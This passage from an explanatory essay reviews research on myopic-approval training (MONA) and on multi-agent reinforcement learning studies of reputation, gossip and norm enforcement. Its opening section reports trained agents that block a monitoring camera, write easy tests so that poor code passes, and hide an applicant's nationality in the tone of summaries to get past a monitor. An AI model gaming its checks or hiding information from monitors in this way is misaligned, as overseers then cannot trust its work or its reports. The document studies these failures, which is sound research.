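where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer looks ahead, but the training gives the agent no credit for rewards that arrive later. If an early step helps the agent only by corrupting a later judgement, the agent gains from it only if the overseer happens to approve of that step.

In the simplest test, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 moves, for a total of 0.90, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20, for a total of 1.80. An ordinary agent, which maximises its total reward, should then block the camera. A MONA agent loses 0.01 for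 the blocking move and earns less approval for it than for pushing the box towards the hole. Only the ordinary agent learned to block the camera.

In the second test, a language model wrote ten checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct checks, even if they were too easy, and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy checks and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it received the same rewards for each step. Its programs scored lower on its own checks but did better on thorough checks it had never seen.

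In the third test, the model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the summary alone. The researchers set up the test so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

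The cause here may differ from that in the similar Google run, where a penalty on what a model said led it to hide the conduct. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The reward for correct decisions was therefore enough to produce the hidden signal, whatever the monitor did.

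An agent trained with MONA earns less of the reward its designers measure, and it can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of its steps. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have discouraged it.

MONA also does not prevent an agent from fooling the judge in a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user, and a model can write a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and designers could usually detect and correct their tricks.

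A judge's approval of a step must also not depend on how the step turns out, because the judge would then be judging results again. In one version of the loan test, the researchers graded each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from it and scoring that decision. The trained model soon began to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because doing so led the copy to the right answer.

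Whether the neighbours on the lake should judge conduct or results depends on what they already understand. They know what a good mooring knot looks like, so they can judge the knot and ignore whether the boat was lucky in the storm. With a new way of sharing the catch, nobody may know in advance which steps are good. If the neighbours had to approve each step, they might reject an improvement because it was unfamiliar. They would learn more by letting a few families try it for a season and then looking at the results, provided someone outside those families weighs the fish.

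## Learning agents that are rewarded for their reputation

MONA's overseer adds approval directly to an agent's reward. On the lake, much of the benefit of approval is indirect. People think well of Marta, and weeks later one of them tows her boat. In evolutionary models, nobody has to notice this connection, because strategies that earn more become more common. But a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn from its own experience that helping others brings a good reputation, and that a good reputation brings help.

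### Reputation labels alone

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents make this discovery. Ten agents met in random pairs and played the two-sided donation game with a cost of 1. After each encounter, a central judge labelled both players 1 or 0 using stern judging, a rule under which it is good to help good partners and refuse bad ones. The labels had no built-in meaning, so the agents had to learn what a 1 was worth. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates it with experience.

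An evolutionary model of ten players predicts about 70% cooperation when the benefit is 5, but the learning agents cooperated barely more than they did under a meaningless rule that labels everyone bad. Even with a benefit of 10, their cooperation reached only about 40%.

Part of the reason is that universal refusal is also stable under stern judging. The agents also behave erratically at first, so their labels are a poor guide to how they will act, and each agent learns as if the others will never change. Another reason may be that the table seems to have included the partner's label but not the agent's own. Such an agent can record that it lost a point by helping a partner labelled 1, but not that the same act earned it a good label, which then led someone else to help it.

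Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, got a similar result with agents that used neural networks instead of tables. Each agent had a public score that rose by one when it cooperated and fell by one when it defected. The agents could use these scores and their memories of past encounters, but cooperation still did not emerge. Reputation was more useful when combined with other mechanisms. For example, agents that could punish their partners cooperated more if they could also choose partners by reputation.

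### Seeds and introspection

Anastassacos and colleagues found two additions that helped. One was to include a few agents that never learn, and always help partners labelled 1 and refuse partners labelled 0. With a benefit of 5, cooperation rose sharply once these agents made up 20% of the population. They gave the labels a reliable meaning, because an agent labelled 1 could now count on help from at least some partners.

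The other addition was an intrinsic reward for what Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection. The agent's reward becomes a weighted average of what it earned and what it would have earned against a copy of itself. Let *a* be the weight on the imagined encounter. Cooperating lowers the real payoff by 1 and raises the imagined one from 0 to 4, so it is worthwhile when

−(1 − *a*) + 4*a* > 0,

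or when *a* is above 0.2. For any cost and benefit the condition is *a* > *c*/*b*, the same ratio that appears in the theory of indirect reciprocity. But this reward does not depend on anyone's approval. It resembles asking what would happen if everyone behaved as I do.

Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%, because the agents did not always agree on which label to reward. Some helped partners labelled 1 and refused those labelled 0, while others did the reverse. An agent labelled 0 that helps others labelled 0 does well against its own copy, so introspection does not lead it to change. With introspection and only 5% planted agents, cooperation reached at least 90%.

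Learning to cooperate was harder when the agents also had to learn how to label one another. Even when half the population was planted agents, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%. The learners then usually settled on image scoring, which ignores who the partner was. Theorists consider this rule unstable, but it is simple to learn, and the planted half of the population could not abandon cooperation.

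### Majorities and minorities

A population can cooperate and still treat some of its members badly. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) divided the players into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. Everyone could see everyone else's reputation and group. The norm could use one assessment rule for acts within a group and another for acts between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's, so if one group earns 1 point for every 4 that the other earns, fairness is 0.25.

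They first calculated which of the 65,536 possible combinations of norms and strategies were stable, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. The minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority always refused to help, but the majority could still cooperate if the minority always refused.

The ratio *c*/*b* may explain this, because a minority member meets another minority member in only about one encounter in ten. If only other minority members help her, a good reputation brings her about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points before she is next a donor, which is less than the 1 point she gives up by helping. For a majority member whose own group cooperates, the same calculation gives 4.5 points.

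Under some biased norms, the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. Others allowed both groups to cooperate fully and do equally well. All the norms that did best used either simple standing or stern judging for acts within a group, and one of those two rules, not necessarily the same one, for acts between groups. A community could therefore hold its own members to a stricter standard than outsiders without treating outsiders worse overall.

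Smit and Santos then simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that used Q-learning. Several norms that were stable in theory did not lead the agents to fair cooperation, even with a benefit of 10. Stern judging and its close variants came close to the theoretical result. With smaller benefits, success depended on how many agents started out cooperative.

This is much better than the 40% that Anastassacos and colleagues found for stern judging with the same benefit. The studies differ in several ways, but one that seems especially important is that an agent in Smit and Santos's simulations credits any help it receives to whatever it last did as a donor. Smit and Santos thus built in the connection between helping and being helped, and the agents had to learn only whether it was strong enough to make helping worthwhile.

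### When others can see who contributes

In these experiments the agents choose between two actions. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses a richer task called Clean Up, in which five players move around a small map with an orchard and a river. A player earns a point for each apple it picks. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, so someone has to leave the orchard to clean the river, which benefits everyone.

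McKee and colleagues gave their agents an intrinsic reward for reputation. It compares an agent's recent cleaning with the group's average, and for a typical agent it is roughly

−2.7 × (amount below average) − 0.18 × (amount above average).

An agent whose cleaning score is one unit below average loses 2.7 points on every step, and one that is a unit above loses 0.18. An agent can avoid a penalty but never gain a bonus. If nobody cleaned, nobody would be below average, so nobody would be penalised. The formula therefore encourages agents to keep up with one another's cleaning, but the need for apples has to motivate them to start.

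The researchers trained 120 agents in an identifiable condition, in which each agent received information about everyone's cleaning. They trained another 120 in an anonymous condition, in which each agent received information only about cleaning within nine squares. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven rounds in each condition. In the identifiable rounds, each person had a different colour and a bar showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous rounds, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own bar.

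Both people and agents cleaned more when they were identifiable, and their groups collected more apples. Both also tended to take turns cleaning rather than each looking after their own stretch of river, and groups that took turns more collected more apples. The shared turn-taking is better evidence for the model than the increase in cleaning, because the formula doesn't specify where or when an agent should clean.

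It is less clear that concern for reputation caused the change in people. They may have cleaned more to look good, to avoid fines or because they could coordinate better. Players could give up 4 points to fine someone 40, and free-riders are easier to fine when others can recognise them. Taking turns is also easier when everyone can see who cleaned last. The researchers know that the agents had a reputation term because they added it, but the formula defined cleaning as good, so no agent judged another.

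### Multiplying the reward by reputation

LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward, uses ratings that agents give one another. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. In every round an agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and the neighbours then rate it. Its reputation *P* is a running average of these ratings and lies between 0 and 1. The reward it learns from is

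*r* = *r*ᵉ × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*P*],

where *r*ᵉ is its payoff from the game and *w* is the share that it keeps whatever its reputation. With *w* = 0.6, an agent with the worst reputation learns from 60% of its payoff and one with the best learns from all of it. Agents also learn how to rate, adjusting their ratings to influence their neighbours' behaviour and so increase their own payoffs.

Against each neighbour, an agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns *T* and a lone cooperator earns *S*, which is negative. Take *T* = 1.3, *S* = −0.33 and *w* = 0.6, and suppose that cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and defectors a reputation of 0, close to what Ren and colleagues observed by the end of training. These are the rewards per neighbour:

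| Neighbours who cooperate | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0 of 4 | −0.30 | 0 |

With the formula, an agent surrounded by cooperators no longer gains by defecting, though one surrounded by defectors still does. An agent needs at least three cooperative neighbours for cooperating to be the better choice, which fits what happened on the grid, where cooperation declined at first, survived in clusters and then spread outwards from them. If *T* rises to 1.37, defecting beside three cooperators is worth 0.62 and cooperating is still worth 0.60, so all four neighbours have to cooperate. That may help explain why cooperation fell from 82% to 15% as *T* rose over this range.

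Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on them. This is a direct comparison of the two jobs that a judgement can do:

| | Mild dilemma (*T* = 1.1, *S* = −0.1) | Harder dilemma (*T* = 1.3, *S* = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations visible but not rewarded | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations visible and rewarded | 100% | 98% |

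Information alone was almost enough in the mild dilemma, but in the harder one it made no difference until reputation also affected the reward. The grid may partly explain the success in the mild dilemma. Its agents met the same four neighbours every round, so they could repay one another directly, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues' agents met random partners.

It is less certain that agents gain much by learning how to rate. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with fixed rules, cooperation reached these levels, with *S* = −0.33:

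| Source of ratings | *T* = 1.30 | *T* = 1.33 | *T* = 1.35 | *T* = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Ren and colleagues' figures, LR2 does only slightly better than image scoring, and it does worse than simple standing when the temptation is strongest, although they conclude that it consistently outperforms the fixed rules.

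Stern judging did best among Smit and Santos's learners but worst here, probably because an agent on the grid has to treat all its neighbours alike. If two of them are good and two are bad, it can't help the first pair and refuse the second, so part of whatever it does counts as bad under stern judging. Helping a bad neighbour also counts as bad under shunning, whereas cooperating always earns a good rating under image scoring and simple standing.

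Cooperation under LR2 is also fragile. With *T* = 1.3 and *S* = −0.33, it fell from 82% to 35% when a tenth of the agents cared only about their game payoffs, and to zero when three-tenths did. It almost disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours. Raising *w* from 0.6 to 0.7 cut it to 15%. With *w* at 0.7, an agent among cooperators gets 0.925 for cooperating and 0.91 for defecting, so it has hardly any difference in reward to learn from.

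*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method called COOPER, criticises the multiplication. A cooperator that meets a defector gets a negative payoff, and multiplying a loss by a larger number makes it worse. With *w* = 0.6, a cooperator exploited by a neighbour incurs a loss of 0.33 if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.20 if its reputation is zero. A good reputation therefore makes being exploited more discouraging. This is most harmful early in training, when defectors are still common.

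The objection is sound, although the multiplier never makes the loss larger than in the original game. It only reduces the loss for agents with bad reputations. For their comparison, Song and colleagues had to reduce what agents gave up by cooperating, because LR2 struggled in harder dilemmas. Lin and colleagues report another weakness, which is that LR2 learned to do the same thing every time in tasks where an agent should treat different partners differently.

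### Adding reputation to the reward

Adding reputation to the payoff avoids this problem, because an agent then gets the same reward for a good reputation whether its partners help or exploit it. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) combines such a reward with opinions that spread from agent to agent.

Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, starting at 0. When it sees another agent behave well or badly, it moves its opinion part of the way towards 1 or −1. Suppose Jonas's opinion of Marta is 0.5, and he weights his old opinion by 0.8 and the new evidence by 0.2. If he sees her do something good, his opinion rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If he sees her do something bad, it falls to 0.2.

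Agents then exchange opinions with everyone within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius, and adopt the average. If Jonas rates Marta at 0.6 and Ines rates her at 0.2, and nobody else is in range, they both end up rating her at 0.4. Agents keep their own opinions if the radius is zero, and everyone adopts the population's average if it is unlimited. An agent's opinion of itself is left out of the average.

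Finally, the system averages everyone's opinion of an agent and smooths the result over recent observations to give its reputation *E*. The agent learns from

*r* = *r*ᵉ + *βE*,

with *β* = 1 in all the experiments. This is the usual formula for an intrinsic reward, with reputation in place of curiosity or praise.

In the first experiment, 15 agents sat at three tables of five, with new seating each round, and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone at their table. Two cooperators each scored 2 and two defectors each scored 1. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Observers always approved of cooperation. They disapproved of defection if they had cooperated themselves, and recorded no verdict if they had also defected. Before choosing, each agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of the others at the table.

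Agents trained without reputation learned to always defect, while those trained with it cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The broadcast radius made little difference to the average.

The payoffs explain most of this. An agent that always cooperates ends up with a reputation of 1. An agent that always defects among cooperators ends up with −1. If everyone defects from the start, nobody records a verdict and reputations stay at 0. The long-run reward per round is then:

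| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else cooperates | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Everyone else defects | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

In the original game, defecting earns 1 more point than cooperating whatever the others do. With the reputation term, defecting and cooperating earn the same among defectors, and cooperating earns 1 more point among cooperators. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either, because an agent that defects once among cooperators gains 1 point immediately and then loses about 2 points of reputation reward over the following rounds, before discounting. If *β* were below 0.5, defecting among cooperators would earn more again, since 2 + *β* would be less than 3 − *β*.

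The agents are therefore no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent would do best by cooperating even if it ignored everything it knew about its partners. Its partners wouldn't have to treat it any differently either, because the reputation reward comes from the training system, not from the other players.

The experiment shows that agents learn to cooperate when the reward for a good reputation is large enough, but not that they cooperate because information about them reaches their partners. The reward is based on the whole population's opinions, whatever the broadcast radius, and the Prisoner's Dilemma results include no condition in which agents keep their opinions to themselves. They also include no condition in which agents see opinions without being rewarded for them, a comparison Ren and colleagues made with LR2. Wu suggests that gossip adds little in this game because each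 agent meets four others every round and soon knows most of the population at first hand.

### What wider gossip changes

The second experiment used Harvest, a game much like fishing on the lake. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and not at all where none are left. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for a while. Observers disapprove when someone takes one of the last two apples in view, and approve when someone next to such an apple leaves it. They disapprove of everyone nearby when no apples are in sight. They also disapprove of firing at an agent in good standing, but not of firing at one with a bad reputation.

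Without reputation, the average return peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to roughly 50 as agents learned to strip the orchard. With reputation, it rose above 110 at every broadcast radius, including zero, so most of the gain did not require agents to share opinions.

Sharing did change how the agents reached these returns. When opinions travelled further, agents left more apples for later in the game, and results varied less from one run to the next. When opinions reached everyone, returns were highest and agents aimed their beams most consistently at those with bad reputations, but the apples were shared less equally than without any reputation system. Wu's explanation is that when everyone knows an agent has a bad reputation, others keep removing it from the game, so it collects fewer apples and may have few chances to improve its standing. When agents shared opinions only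 locally, they kept most of the benefits without this loss of equality.

This is better evidence that information affects how agents treat one another, since the researchers varied only the broadcast radius, but the radius also affects the reward. Suppose only one of the nine other agents ever sees Marta, and it always approves of her. If agents keep their opinions to themselves, the other eight agents' opinions of her stay at 0 and her reputation can't rise above 1/9. If opinions reach everyone, the others adopt the average each time, and repeated approval from the same observer can eventually bring her reputation close to 1. Wider gossip can therefore make the same good conduct up to nine times as rewarding. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to calculate the reward the same way in every condition and vary only which opinions the agents can see.

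The agents in both games also report their opinions truthfully and judge by rules the researchers wrote. In Harvest, an agent that could lie would have a reason to damage a rival's reputation, because others could then fire at the rival without blame.

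## Learning agents that learn how to judge

In Harvest, agents disapproved of taking the last apples because the designers had written that rule. A newcomer to the lake such as Ines has no designer to give her rules, so she has to work out what her neighbours object to, and she may then start objecting to the same things herself. Researchers have built learning agents that do something similar.

### Learning what the group punishes

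Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built the Classifier Norm Model, the closest artificial counterpart to Ines, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Its agents move around a small map and can sanction one another with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50. A second hit before the mark fades takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

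Whenever one agent has another in range, it either fires, which counts as disapproval, or holds back, which counts as approval. Every agent then receives a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, but the record is more informative than most gossip. The equivalent on the lake would be for everyone to receive a photograph of what Jonas was looking at and a note of whether he shouted.

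Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that here sorts scenes into approved and disapproved. For each scene *s*, it gives a probability Ψ(*s*) that the punisher fired. Let *z* be 1 if the punisher did fire and 0 if it held back. Over *M* records, training reduces the loss

*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*s*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*s*))].

If the classifier predicts a 0.9 probability of punishment, it adds 0.11 to the loss when the punisher acts and 2.30 when it doesn't, so the classifier learns most from its confident mistakes.

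The agent also gets an intrinsic reward for punishing as it thinks the group would:

| What the agent does | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| Fires when Ψ(*s*) is at least 0.5 | +*α* |
| Fires when Ψ(*s*) is below 0.5 | −*β* |
| Holds back | 0 |

In the main experiments *β* was twice *α*, so an agent lost twice as much for firing at the wrong agent as it gained for firing at the right one. The agent gets no bonus for obeying the norm. It has to learn from the game's own rewards that agents who disobey get less done and lose points. It also loses nothing by never punishing, whereas Boyd and Richerson's moralists punish people who fail to punish.

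The training procedure helps explain how a norm can start by accident. Agents seldom fire, so each round of training uses up to 32 scenes in which the punisher fired and 1,024 in which it did not, and gives the two groups equal weight. A prediction of 0.5 therefore means that a scene is equally typical of both groups, not that half of all punishers would fire. Suppose half the agents in range are grey, and others happen to fire at 3% of the grey agents and 1% of the rest. Grey agents then appear in 75% of the scenes with firing and 49% of those without, so the classifier's prediction for scenes with grey agents is about 0.6. Everyone now earns a bonus for firing at grey agents, although almost nobody did so before. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, because training magnifies weak early patterns.

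### Berries that nobody preferred

In the first of their two games, 16 agents share an orchard with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. An agent can replant any place in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is. By the game's formula, an orchard of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. All the agents would benefit from agreeing on a colour, but the two halves prefer different ones, and each agent would rather eat than plant.

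Agents take on the colour they last planted and often turn grey when they eat, so others can see who has been planting and which colour they support.

In 20 runs, the most common colour filled more than half the orchard on average. The agents also earned more than ordinary learners did, even after the penalties for punishment. The second game was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if agents concentrate on removing one kind. Over 10 runs, the Classifier Norm Model again improved both coordination and returns. The number of hits stayed about the same in the orchard and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used the beam rather than from less punishment.

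Some runs settled on blue, though no agent preferred it. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and fired at those who were not planting, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. Agents were then likely to fire at others that replanted in red.

The blue norm earns the group less than a red or green norm would. In an all-red orchard, half the agents get 2 points per berry and the other half get 1. In an all-blue orchard everyone gets 1, so half the agents are worse off and nobody is better off. But an all-blue orchard is still better than no agreement. An even mixture would produce only a third as many berries, worth an average of 1.67 points each even if every red and green berry went to an agent that preferred it. The group would earn nearly twice as much from blue alone. The blue norm is therefore better than Boyd and Richerson's useless custom, although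 the group could have reached a red or green norm just as easily.

The agents cannot discover this by watching one another, because the records show what the group punishes but not what it would gain under another norm. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023) instead describes an evolutionary search through possible norms. When the search favoured simple norms, repeated runs arrived at similar ones, which brought groups close to the best welfare they could achieve. Such a search can try a norm on a whole simulated group and start again if it works badly, but neighbours who share a real lake cannot reset it.

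### What the agents had to be given

Vinitsky and colleagues tested parts of their design in Clean Up, with ten runs for each change. In one test, agents trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had observed themselves. They did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that received every record. Their private records could have been less useful because there were fewer of them, because each agent saw an unrepresentative selection, or both. The difference is good evidence that informing an audience helps, because the beam had the same effect on its targets in both versions. In Wu's gossip experiments, wider gossip also changed the reward for good conduct.

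In the main experiments, agents stopped training their classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, which fixed each agent's view of what the group disapproved of. In another test, they kept training them throughout the game, and returns rose sharply and then quickly collapsed. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest two explanations. Once nearly everyone obeys a norm, agents see few violations and may forget how to recognise them. Or agents may keep firing at random after most free-riders have reformed, so that the classifier learns to label cooperation as disapproved of. The norm lasted in the main experiments only because the designers stopped the agents from revising it, which helps explain why a group that settles on blue may have trouble leaving it.

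These agents offer a partial test of Heyes's claim that people can learn norms without an inborn mechanism for it. They learned the content of the norm with an ordinary image classifier, and learned to comply by trial and error. But the designers told them which events were sanctions and gave them a motive to punish as others did. Sripada and Stich would count that motive as part of the norm system they propose. The designers also made conduct visible as colour, and the classifier processed only one frame at a time, so it could not have learned a norm against breaking a promise, for example.

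People also seem able to learn more abstract rules about how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) treats these rules as norms in their own right, and examines whether people who watch others punish one kind of offence apply the same principle to new kinds. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends building AI agents that are competent in such matters. It argues that societies get self-interested people to behave well by classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

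### Practising on a pointless rule

Some rules may be useful because they teach people how to enforce other rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so an agent that falls ill can't easily tell which berry caused it. When other agents punish it for eating the poisonous berry, it can more easily link that berry to the illness, so the agents benefited from a taboo on the berry.

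The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. With both taboos in place, agents learned to punish violations and to comply faster and more reliably than with the useful taboo alone, and they did better in the middle of training. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 version of the work, concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

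A likely explanation is that the second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. If an agent meets two others a day that have eaten the poisonous berry and two that have eaten the harmless one, making the harmless berry taboo as well doubles its opportunities to learn how to punish. The researchers supplied the classification of what was taboo, so the result concerns how agents learn to enforce and obey a known rule, not how they learn which rule the group has.

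Staying ashore on the calmest day of the week could have a similar benefit if families learned from it how to deal with someone who keeps small fish. But they would still lose a day's fishing every week after learning this, and a benefit that appears midway through training is a poor reason to keep a custom for generations.

### Learning to judge from the payoffs alone

Agents in the Classifier Norm Model copy the group's judgements, whereas agents trained with COOPER, Song and colleagues' method, invent their own. They start with no idea of what a good reputation is and get no reward for having one.

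In most of the experiments, ten agents play a donation game in random pairs for 50 rounds, and both partners choose whether to help. Helping takes 0.3 points from the helper and gives the partner 0.5. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent between −1 and 1, starting at 0, and shares its opinions with its neighbours in a social network. A round has three steps:

1. The gossip module combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours.
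2. The policy uses the resulting opinions to decide whether to help today's partner.
3. The interaction module revises the agent's opinion of that partner, using what both did in their last two encounters.

All three parts are neural networks that train together. The main term of the loss is

−Σ *A* log *π*(*a* | *o*, *ξ*),

where *π* is the policy, *a* the action, *o* what the agent observes, *ξ* the opinions that the two modules have produced, and *A* the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. If an action pays off, training makes it more likely, partly by changing the policy and partly by changing how the agent forms opinions. An opinion is useful to the agent if it leads to profitable choices, whether or not it is fair.

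Song and colleagues first put a single COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules. In one test, the other nine helped only agents whose reputation was above 0.5. They raised their opinion of a partner by 0.25 each time it helped them. Without gossip, the COOPER agent would have had to help each of them three times before getting anything back, losing 0.9 points in the process. Each later encounter would have earned it 0.2 points. Since two agents meet only five or six times in 50 rounds, it would not have recovered its losses. With gossip, helping one agent also improved its reputation with others. The COOPER agent learned to help, and its help led the others to start cooperating among themselves. In a mixed group, another COOPER agent helped unconditional helpers slightly less often than the rest, apparently because it could exploit them without much damage to its reputation.

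In these tests, an extra term in the loss encouraged the agent to agree with its neighbours. Song and colleagues removed that term when every agent used COOPER, so the agents learned how to judge from the game's payoffs, with only a standard term added to encourage exploration. The agents helped in 73% of cases on a network with a few well-connected hubs.

Cooperation fell significantly when the researchers removed the gossip module, and it did not emerge at all when they removed the interaction module. Without the interaction module, agents learn nothing from experience that gossip could spread. All opinions start at 0, and averaging them through gossip leaves them at 0.

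The 73% depends on favourable conditions. Cooperation fell to 38% when every opinion started at 1, perhaps because opinions could then only go down. With the same number of training steps, groups of 30 and 60 reached only 40% and 34%. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes longer to reach everyone in a larger network. When agents could misreport their opinions to their own advantage, cooperation in the group of ten fell to 47%.

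### A norm unlike the leading eight

Under the leading eight, a good person who helps another good person stays good, and one who refuses becomes bad. COOPER agents that could all gossip with one another learned something close to the reverse. An agent lowered its opinion of a partner by about 1 after helping that partner, and raised it by about 1 after refusing to help. It helped partners it rated above −0.3, refused those below −0.6, and sometimes helped those in between.

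If Jonas and Marta both follow this rule and start with neutral opinions, they help each other, and each then thinks badly of the other. At their next meeting they both refuse, which returns their opinions to neutral, and the cycle repeats. Jonas's opinion of Marta depends on whether he helped her last time, not on what she did, so it works more like a reminder of whose turn it is than a judgement of her conduct.

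Song and colleagues say that the policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by being the only one to change. They check what happens if one player refuses once and then returns to the rule. That player gets 0.5 points and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2 as before. But Marta could also refuse every time:

| | Marta follows the rule | Marta always refuses |
|---|---|---|
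| First encounter | Both help, and she gets 0.2 | Only Jonas helps, and she gets 0.5 |
| Second encounter | Both refuse, and she gets 0 | Both refuse, and she gets 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Jonas would keep helping her every second time, because his opinion of her depends only on his own actions. The simplified rule is therefore not an equilibrium. The full networks may be harder to exploit, since they also respond to gossip and to the agent's own reputation. Even so, the fact that agents cooperate and exchange opinions doesn't show that they have learned to reward good conduct.

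The norm also varied with an agent's place in the network. On the network with hubs, the hubs behaved much like the agents above. Agents with few connections helped only some of the time after an encounter in which both agents had helped, and always helped otherwise. They were therefore more reliable towards a partner who had just refused them than towards one who had just helped, which is the opposite of how people would behave under most of the leading eight. Song and colleagues think the agents with few connections became more cooperative because they depended more on their own experience.

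### Tracing credit through other people's opinions

Part of the difficulty in all these experiments is that the benefits of a good deed arrive late and indirectly. If Marta gives Petra some fish, and a week later Tomas lends Marta a net because he heard Petra praise her, Marta may never connect the loan with her gift.

Marta's own judgements have even less direct effects. If she praises Tomas, Ines may help him, and his improved standing may make him readier to help Marta. It may also change how much weight others give to anything he says about her. Every act or rating changes several reputations, which affect further acts and ratings, and some of the consequences eventually return to the person who started them. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. Trial-and-error methods treat all these effects as noise, while the immediate loss of points from giving is a very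 clear signal. Smit and Santos avoided much of the problem by having each agent credit any help it received to its last act as a donor.

Lin and colleagues' own method, the reciprocity gradient, calculates the effect of an act by following it through other agents' opinions. Suppose Marta can choose how much to give, and two donors will meet her before anyone rates her again. For each extra unit that she gives, her total changes by

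−*c* + 2*b* × (change in rating) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in help per unit of reputation).

As before, *c* = 1 and *b* = 5. If giving one more unit raises her rating by 0.8, the rating counts for a quarter of her reputation, and donors give 0.6 more for each unit of reputation, the result is −1 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2, so she should give more. If donors responded half as strongly, the result would be −0.4 and she should give less.

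This covers only the shortest route. The full calculation also adds up every longer route, which the software that trains neural networks can do in a single backward pass through a record of the game. In a small example with three agents, Lin and colleagues checked the calculation by slightly changing one number inside an agent and replaying the game. The predicted slope was 0.0100, and the observed slope was 0.0101.

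Marta can't directly observe how strongly Jonas responds to a reputation. A learning agent in her position therefore builds one model of how each of the others acts and another of how each rates people. It trains these models to reduce the squared difference between their predictions and what the others publicly do. It then holds the models fixed, replays recorded pairings with the models in place of the real agents, and changes its own behaviour in the direction that would have earned more. The models have to be smooth, so that a slightly larger gift leads to a slightly different rating, because otherwise the agent would have no slope to follow.

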